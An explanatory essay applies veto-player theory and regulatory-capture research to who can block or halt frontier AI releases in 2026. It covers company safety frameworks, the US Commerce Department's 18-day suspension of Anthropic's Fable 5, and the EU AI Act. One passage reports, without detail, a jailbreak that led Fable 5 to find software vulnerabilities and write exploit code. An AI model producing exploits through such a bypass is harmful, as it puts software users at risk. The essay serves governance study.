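# How many veto points AI deployment oversight can have before it stalls or gets captured

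## What is a veto point, and what counts as a stalled or captured overseer?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer may need approval from several people or bodies inside and outside the company. Deployment oversight covers these checks and the power to halt a model that is already running. Each additional required approval creates another chance to catch a dangerous model or delay a useful one. It also changes how hard an interested party must work to sway the decision or get around it.

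Political scientists studied the same problem long before AI, in constitutions that send a new law through two chambers and a president. Most of the vocabulary here comes from them, and the rest comes from people who study regulators.

### Stages and actors

A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which somebody can stop the decision. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, applied the idea to Switzerland, France and Sweden, where leading doctors all opposed government control of their fees and working conditions. The Swedish doctors lost the most, although their position was strong on paper. Well over 90% of them belonged to a single association, and Sweden had fewer doctors per head than the other two countries. Immergut explains the result by the stages each reform had to pass through. Sweden's Social Democrats held disciplined majorities, so parliament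 confirmed whatever the cabinet had settled. French cabinets of the 1940s and 1950s had no stable majority, and deputies could defeat a bill. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum.

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is whatever continues if nobody decides anything. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts one veto player in Greece, where parliament alone can change a law, and three in the United States: the House, the Senate and the President. A committee that votes by majority is one veto player however many members it has, because no member can block a change alone. A veto point is a stage at which a veto player can block a change, and the number of points can differ from the number of players. For example, a company board that must approve both a model's training and its release is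 one veto player at two veto points.

A binding veto is a refusal that holds even when the developer or another body disagrees. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish this power from recommending a stop, asking for a delay and publishing concerns, and they observe that independent evaluators of AI laboratories can look and warn but not stop. A refusal that the chief executive can overrule is weaker than a binding veto, though overruling it may be awkward. The American president's veto is weaker in the same way, because two thirds of both chambers can override it. Tsebelis points out in a note to his earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), that this makes it possible to pass laws the president dislikes.

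Stop authority, by contrast, is the power to halt a model that is already released or running. A reviewer with a veto can block a release by doing nothing, but a model keeps running until a supervisor with stop authority acts. A stop may also come too late. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

Some vetoes exist only on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stop authority with triggers so narrow that it never applies, and they suggest asking whether anyone has ever used or tested the stop. Their cautionary case is the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years but never used the strongest of those powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

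### One release, three reviewers

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and three reviewers look at it: the company's own safety committee, an outside testing institute and a government office. The committee and the office approve the release, but the institute rejects it because, in its tests, the model gave usable help with making a toxin. Whether the model is released depends on how the process combines the three decisions.

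| Yes votes | All must agree | Two of three suffice | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | release | release | release |
| 2 | hold | release | release |
| 1 | hold | hold | release |
| 0 | hold | hold | hold |

Three reviewers can answer in eight different ways. The unanimity rule releases the model in one of the eight, the two-of-three rule in four, and the any-one rule in seven.

Under unanimity, each reviewer is a veto player, so the institute can block the release alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Under the any-one rule, blocking the release takes three refusals, so the developer needs approval only from the most favorable reviewer. This rule arises, even if nobody chose it, whenever a developer may pick one reviewer from an approved list. Under a two-of-three rule, the reviewers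 form one collective veto player, because any two can block the release or force it through but no single reviewer can do either.

The European Union once moved between two of these arrangements. Until 1987 its Council of Ministers in practice decided by unanimity, so every government had a veto. The Single European Act then brought in qualified majority voting. By Tsebelis's account, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments had also just agreed that they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

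Designers of AI controls face the same choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that enforce a set of rules agreed between states. If every approver must sign each new set of rules, any one of them can in effect veto the whole industry's operations. The paper acknowledges that this might be desirable, given what is at stake for everyone. It also considers requiring only some of the approvers to sign, and allowing a state that dislikes the new rules to fall back on a stricter baseline set.

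### Why a list of bodies gives the wrong count

The number of vetoes can be higher or lower than the number of bodies on an organisation chart that have a say.

The count of veto points comes out too high when some of the bodies never disagree. Sweden had two parliamentary chambers but usually no veto point that doctors could use. Tsebelis corrects the count by listing the institutions, replacing any that a stable coalition controls with the coalition's parties, and then removing every player whose preferences lie between those of the others. He calls such a player "absorbed", because it will accept anything that all the others accept. A French president adds a great deal to the count when opposed to the parliamentary majority, but nothing when from the same camp. In the invented case, suppose that the government office is always stricter than the company's committee and more lenient than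 the institute. If decisions must be unanimous, the office's consent makes no difference to what can be released, although getting it may still take time.

The count is too low when someone has a veto that the chart does not list. The US Senate formally passes bills by simple majority, but a senator can block a bill by prolonging debate unless three fifths of the chamber vote to end it, which in practice gives the minority party a veto. Other vetoes come from political bargains. *Veto Players* (2013), a textbook chapter, notes that parties can gain one by joining a governing coalition. A Danish liberal leader, quoted in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, said of one such government, "We could stop everything we did not like."

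Absences can also create veto points. Tsebelis calculates that when a parliament requires a majority of all its members and a third are absent, a measure needs the votes of three quarters of those present. Likewise, if approval requires two yes votes from three reviewers and the government office has no staff to do its review, the committee and the institute must both agree, which gives each an unintended veto. A reviewer who refuses everything has the same effect.

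The number of veto points also changes over time. In 1948 the Swedish government had enough seats in parliament to put doctors on state salaries, but it backed down after a fierce press campaign before an election. It put hospital doctors on full-time salaries in 1969, when that threat had passed. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to use a veto point depends on how settled the party system is. Anyone counting veto points therefore has to specify who holds them and on what date.

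### Telling a stall from a refusal

A stall is a failure to decide in time when some available decision would be better than none. A model staying unreleased is not enough to show a stall. If the model really does help people make toxins, the oversight process is working when it holds the model back. Tsebelis makes the same point about laws. Whether people want stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo, which is a tautology, but one that people often forget.

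Suppose the institute refuses on the twentieth day, attaches its test results and states what would change its mind. That is a justified refusal, or at least one that others can check. Suppose instead that it asks for a third round of tests without saying what result would satisfy it, and the deadline passes. If all three reviewers have also written that they would accept a version with the chemistry functions switched off, and nobody puts that version to a decision, the process has stalled by the reviewers' own standards.

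Telling the two apart requires a record of the dates, the reasons and the alternatives considered. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to be recorded, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged it beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. They also want reviewers to define a review before it starts, so that it has an end. A count of refusals alone is less useful, because frequent refusals can result from vigilant reviewers or from careless work earlier in the process.

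A stall is clearest when at least one option was in the winset, the set of alternatives that every required veto player prefers to the status quo. It is harder to identify when one reviewer sincerely prefers no release to every version on offer. An outsider may still think the public is worse off without a release, but that is a disagreement with the reviewer's judgement and can't be settled from the record alone.

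### Telling capture from influence

Capture means steering an overseer's decisions away from its mandate and towards a private or partisan interest. Scholars such as Samuel Huntington wrote about it in the 1950s, but the best-known statement is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

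People use the word "capture" loosely, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could contest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest, and show that the special interest acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of that shift. Showing that the interest had a motive or benefited is not enough. Their main cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer advised a client not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that the lawyer expected capture to happen.

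The public interest is the vaguest part of the test. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the purposes written into statute, which for an AI reviewer would mean its written mandate. Suppose the law requires the government office to see independent test results before it approves anything. If the office approves the model and the developer profits, that alone doesn't show capture, because a decision that suits an industry may also suit the public, as Carpenter observes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). The case for capture is strong if the developer pressed the office to waive the tests and the office did so for this developer with no safety reason on file.

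Arguing for a position in public is lawful influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, which counts against the worry that companies would swamp officials with technical material. The study found little support for the view that comments alone lead to capture. It measured what commenters submitted, not what officials did with it, so whether private meetings or job offers lead to capture remains an open question.

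Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribery and promises of later employment as corruption rather than capture, whereas Carpenter and Moss's definition allows for capture by any mechanism. The broader definition seems more useful for judging a release process, because an approval puts the same model on the market whether it was won by bribery or by other influence.

Groups other than developers may also try to capture an overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten and who might try to sway a central regulator. They would presumably want it to refuse deployments, so a captured overseer can block a good model as well as approve a bad one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds that the regulator itself can be the threat,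 a danger that such proposals seldom address. Capture also comes in degrees, and Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the distorted oversight than with none.

### Choosing the approver

Forum shopping means choosing the approver or jurisdiction expected to be most favourable. It doesn't require capture, because the developer avoids the strict reviewer rather than influencing it. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that chose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. For AI, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* predicts that regulatory havens will emerge wherever countries adopt rules unevenly.

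A related move is to bypass an approver altogether. When President Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances from the French right-wing majority, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. That was constitutional, and a developer's change of route doesn't prove bad faith either. A record points to forum shopping when a reviewer signals that it will refuse approval, the developer then files the unchanged model elsewhere, and the papers contain no other reason for the change. The same transfer would be sensible if the developer made it because the second office had the laboratory to run the tests.

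How many binding vetoes can a frontier AI release face before adding another causes more harm through stalls, capture and evasion than it prevents by catching dangerous models?

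## Who can block a frontier AI release today?

As of December 2026, no US law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market about a day after hearing of a flaw, and two weeks later it persuaded a rival company to hold back a new model. A developer that counted only its formal approvers would have left out the government, whose objection mattered most.

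The table covers a closed model, meaning one that customers reach through the developer's servers, from an American company.

| Who | What they can stop | Authority | Used? | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Training, release and continued service | Control of the model; the company's safety framework | Yes, at Anthropic in November 2026 | The board |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | A release | Company rules and commitments to two state attorneys general | No known case | The nonprofit board that appoints it |
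| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | General release of models with dangerous capabilities | The company's safety framework | No known case | Google's leadership |
| US Commerce Department | Access by foreigners, which in June meant access by anyone | Export-control law | Yes, June 2026 | The president, Congress and perhaps the courts |
| White House cyber and science offices | Nothing by law | Requests | Yes, GPT-5.6 in June 2026 | The developer, by declining |
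| Agencies that test models under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing under the order | Voluntary access before release | Tests only | The developer, by declining |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Availability in the EU | The AI Act | No known case | The EU's courts |
| California's attorney general | Nothing directly, but can seek fines | State transparency law | No known stop | State courts |
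| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Agreements with developers | Tests only | The developer, by declining |

### Inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. The frameworks differ in who decides whether a model is released.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided since 2024 whether to release a model. Co-founder Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer that year. The company tells its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, about major decisions, but it does not need their consent to release a model.

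Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time. On paper, the committee's veto is the strongest internal veto at the three companies, because the people who hold it do not run the business.

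Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies to models that reach a "critical capability level". Before general release of such a model, a corporate governance body must accept its safety case, the written argument that its risks are tolerable. The framework does not name any individual who would make that decision.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but dropped that pledge in February 2026, as TIME reported.

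The clearest use of an internal stop came nine months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The decision shows that a chief executive can hold back a valuable product, but not whether anyone at Anthropic could stop a release that he wanted.

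Outsiders are gaining access to the companies without gaining a veto. In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, citing bank supervision as a model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the comparison leaves out a bank supervisor's independence and powers. The supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. The researchers could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

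### An order that rules out licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the order deals mainly with that kind of risk. The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

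Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a label that the NSA's director assigns. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order lets the agencies examine a model but gives them no power to block its release.

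Section 3(c) goes further and provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But this limit applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of covered models is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how the agencies will pay for the work.

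An official confirmed to CBS News on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework, but did not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not published it in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic things that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) does report that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework therefore adds no check on the advanced open models from Chinese laboratories.

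### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to stop it helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

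That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the finding with White House officials on Thursday, 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said that the hacking skills of other companies' models were also a concern.

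Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. It is not clear whether Jassy expected one. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei refused to act and the administration then reluctantly imposed controls, Fortune (2026) reported.

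The letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

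Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence the general rules don't require. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, explained the procedure to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications alongside Commerce, but they don't have to formally approve an is-informed letter, so Commerce could impose the requirement alone.

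Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

The published evidence makes the danger look small and the shutdown look more like a mistake than a justified block. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small, and the government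 has not published its own evidence. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar that Mythos had set.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. In a letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The questions included what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, what would lead it to lift the restriction, and who in the administration would decide. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the directive.

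On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July.

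Anthropic also promised that, for future models, it would give government testers earlier access to the models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

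### How the government limited GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

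Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had assessed Sol, the most powerful version, as below the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had planned to release the models broadly but was limiting the launch at the government's request. It did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought doing so was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

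CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light. The company released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The government does not appear to have issued OpenAI a legal order, so the company could in principle have refused. But Anthropic had turned down a request two weeks earlier and received an order the same day, and OpenAI's managers must have known that a refusal might lead to one.

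### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House denies that it approves releases. After reports that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, an official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official also cited the executive order's ban on mandatory licensing. The White House responded similarly later in July, after a CNBC report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun deciding which companies could have the newest models early.

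Adam Conner argues the opposite in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner says the administration now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets it first and when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. In Conner's view, these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but some of the best evidence for its view comes from officials. One told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

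The strongest doubts about the licensing label concern the law. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter stands on "very shaky legal ground" because it relies on powers that weren't designed for publicly accessible AI systems. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites a legal analysis that finds it unsettled whether letting a foreigner prompt a model on an American server counts as an export, since the software never leaves the country. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. If a judge accepted these arguments, the government would lose the threat behind its requests.

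The Commerce Department's veto held for 18 days against a company that objected publicly, and nobody has yet defeated it in court. Conner is therefore right about the power. Under a normal licensing system, an applicant would also know what standard to meet, how long a decision should take and where to appeal. The arrangement of summer 2026 provided none of this information. Anthropic believes government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute. Rasser proposes a dedicated review agency with emergency powers, while Conner wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

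### Europe, the states and Britain

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission's AI Office does the technical work and may open talks with the developer before the Commission makes a request. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

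The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Even now, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but the Act does not make the developer wait for the AI Office's approval. The Commission has authority to stop a model in one very large market, the EU, but a model removed there could remain available everywhere else.

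American states have less power over releases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. A developer can still release a model after reporting that it poses serious risks.

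In December 2025, President Trump directed advisers to work with Congress on a single federal AI policy that would override conflicting state rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order left California's law in place because only Congress or the courts can displace a state law.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and has no legal power to block a release. Its findings may still lead a developer to fix a weakness. In the Fable case, it helped attack the safeguards before launch but had no formal say in the release or the shutdown.

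### Which vetoes are real

Rosenbacke and colleagues say a credible answer to "who can say no?" must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, they would rather the organisation admit that than describe its process.

The Commerce Department meets these conditions better than any other outside body. Lutnick signed the letter, which took effect on 12 June and kept two models from the public for 18 days. The department does less well on lifting a block. Six days into the shutdown, four members of Congress still had to ask who could restore access and on what criteria. The department also falls well short of the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, which would have published triggers for using its powers and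 time limits for each step.

Anthropic's leadership also meets the conditions, because Amodei is named on a dated decision to wait at least six weeks. This veto is weak, however, because the person who used it is also the one who normally approves releases. OpenAI's board committee has a named chair and a written power, but there is no public record of that power being used to stop a release or being tested, so its veto remains unproven. Google DeepMind's framework fails the first condition because it names nobody. The European Commission's power has a start date, but there is no known case of its use so far.

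An OpenAI release therefore faces four formal vetoes, held by the company's leadership, its board committee, the Commerce Department and, for the EU market, the European Commission. Only the leadership has to approve the release beforehand, and if the other three do nothing, the model goes out. An Anthropic release faces three vetoes, since Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's committee. For Google, the number depends on whether its governance bodies can refuse the company's leadership, which the framework leaves unclear.

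Two of these vetoes, the developer's and the US administration's, have worked in practice. The White House offices that held back GPT-5.6 and the Commerce Department all answer to the president, so under Tsebelis's counting method they are one veto player with two ways to act. CAISI, the NSA's testers, the UK institute and the evaluators inside the companies only advise. California's transparency law lets the state fine a developer but not halt a release.

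## Why do more veto players make the existing state of affairs harder to change?

An OpenAI release faces four formal vetoes and an Anthropic release three, but the number of vetoes is a poor guide to how hard a decision is to reach. Two approvers who want opposite things may never agree, even if four who want nearly the same thing might agree in an afternoon. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis argues that the status quo gets harder to change as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move apart, and as each player becomes more united internally.

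He measures the difficulty by the size of the winset, which is the set of alternatives that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. If the winset is large, many proposals could pass, and some will probably also satisfy other constraints, such as a budget. If it is small, anything that can pass is close to the status quo, and the players may decide that such a small change isn't worth negotiating. If it is empty, nothing can pass. A large winset doesn't guarantee change, because players who could agree may still fail to.

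### Release conditions on a line

Suppose the conditions that every frontier release must meet lie on a scale from 0 (lax) to 100 (strict). At 0, a developer only has to declare its model safe. At 100, the developer must wait through a year of outside tests and then sell only to vetted customers. The current conditions are at 20. Each body that must consent to a change has an ideal point on the scale and prefers settings closer to that point.

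A player will therefore accept any setting that is closer to its ideal than 20 is. These settings run from 20 to the point equally far on the other side of its ideal. More generally, a player with ideal *x* facing a status quo *s* accepts anything between *s* and 2*x* − *s*. A player at 40 accepts settings between 20 and 60, and a player at 60 accepts settings between 20 and 100. If both must agree, they can settle on anything between 20 and 60, where their ranges overlap.

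The table shows what happens when a third player must also consent.

| Ideal of the added player | What it accepts | What all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| 55 | 20 to 90 | 20 to 60 |
| 80 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 60 |
| 15 | 10 to 20 | no change |

The player at 30 halves the range, even though it also wants stricter conditions. The player at 55 makes no difference, because it would accept anything that the other two accept. The player at 15 blocks every change because it wants looser conditions, even though it is only five points from the status quo.

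None of the four newcomers widens the range of proposals that can pass, and no newcomer could, because a proposal that satisfies three players must also satisfy any two of them. Tsebelis states this as his first proposition, and it holds for any number of issues. When all the players want to move in the same direction, the one closest to the status quo limits how far policy can move.

### The core, and players who make no difference

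The unanimity core is the set of outcomes that nobody can change without leaving at least one player worse off. On a line, it runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, so for players at 40 and 60 it covers 40 to 60. If the conditions stood at 50, any tightening would hurt one player and any loosening would hurt the other. The actual status quo of 20 is outside this core, so the two players can agree to change it. Adding the player at 15 extends the core down to 15. The core then includes 20, so the conditions stay there.

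The distance between veto players' positions can matter more than the number of players. Two players at 10 and 90 on the scale make every setting between those points impossible to change, while ten players between 45 and 55 do this for a range of at most ten points.

The core also explains the absorption rule, since a player whose ideal already lies inside the core, such as the one at 55, doesn't enlarge it. Tsebelis proves the rule using the halfway point between the status quo and a proposal. For a move from 20 to 50, the halfway point is 35, and everyone with an ideal above 35 is closer to 50 than to 20. If the players at 40 and 60 are both above the halfway point, anyone between them must be too.

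The player at 80 also makes no difference in the table, but it would if the conditions had already risen to 70. The players at 40 and 60 could then agree to loosen them to anything down to 50, and the player at 80 would refuse. The player at 55 would still accept any change that the players at 40 and 60 agreed on. So an approver that looks redundant under lax rules may become decisive once the rules have tightened, unless the other approvers absorb it.

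A constitution with strict amendment rules can also be easy to change. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of his 2025 book *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis points to Mexico, where an amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and a majority of the states. Before 1994 a single party, the PRI, had the qualified majority and could amend the constitution at will.

Conversely, a large shift of opinion may change almost nothing. The same chapter describes seven legislators spaced along a line, five of whom must agree to amend a constitution. Any provision between the third and fifth legislators can't be amended. Then five of the seven move to the right, three of them further than anyone had stood before. Only provisions between the third legislator's old and new positions can now be changed. If the rule requires six votes, nothing can change, because the second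 legislator hasn't moved.

### Committees and a second issue

Many veto players are committees, and a committee that votes by majority on a single scale behaves like its middle member. Suppose the status quo is at 20 and reviewers at 15, 40 and 60 decide by a two-of-three vote. The reviewers at 40 and 60 can outvote the one at 15 and move the status quo to any point between 20 and 60. If all three had to agree, they could not change it.

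A second issue can break the deadlock by giving each side something it wants. Suppose the reviewers must also decide how gradually developers widen access to a new model, on a scale from 0 (everyone on the first day) to 100 (a year of staged access), and that the status quo is again 20. The reviewer who wanted 15 on release conditions wants 60 on access, and the other two want 40. Somebody now proposes raising the conditions to 30 and the access rule to 40. If both scales matter equally, this package is closer to every reviewer's ideal than the status quo is. For the reviewer who had objected, the distance falls from about 40 to 25.

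But the second issue can also make a veto matter when it made no difference before. If the player at 55 is added back and wants no staged access at all, the package is about 47 from its ideal and the status quo only about 40, so that player refuses the package. All four players would accept a different package, with conditions at 35 and access at 30, if someone thought to propose it.

These sums depend on the equal weights. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that without this assumption the theory would support almost no general conclusions, because even many players could easily agree if each cared about a different issue.

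Internal cohesion matters once a committee votes on two issues, because there is usually no middle member and different majorities can form behind different packages. Tsebelis handles this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members in half. If its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo and its radius is *r*, every change the committee could approve lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. A single person at the centre would accept only changes within *d*. *r* tends to be larger when the members are more scattered, which leaves more room for small changes that a single person would have refused. Tsebelis thinks this explains why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed in Congress while smaller changes were possible later.

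In a committee that needs a supermajority, by contrast, divisions among members make change harder, because the extra votes have to come from members further from the centre.

### What Ganghof doubts

Ganghof accepts that people who hold a veto will use it to further their interests, and calls this plain common sense. But he objects that explanations based on veto players are too easy to construct after the event.

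Most of the difficulty comes from preferences, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. It is circular, for example, to say that an approver blocked a release because it was opposed when the only evidence of its opposition is that it blocked the release. Published estimates of political parties' positions avoid this circularity but are crude. König, Luig and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Policy Positions of Veto Players in Parliamentary Democracies*, call them "remarkably context-free and invariant".

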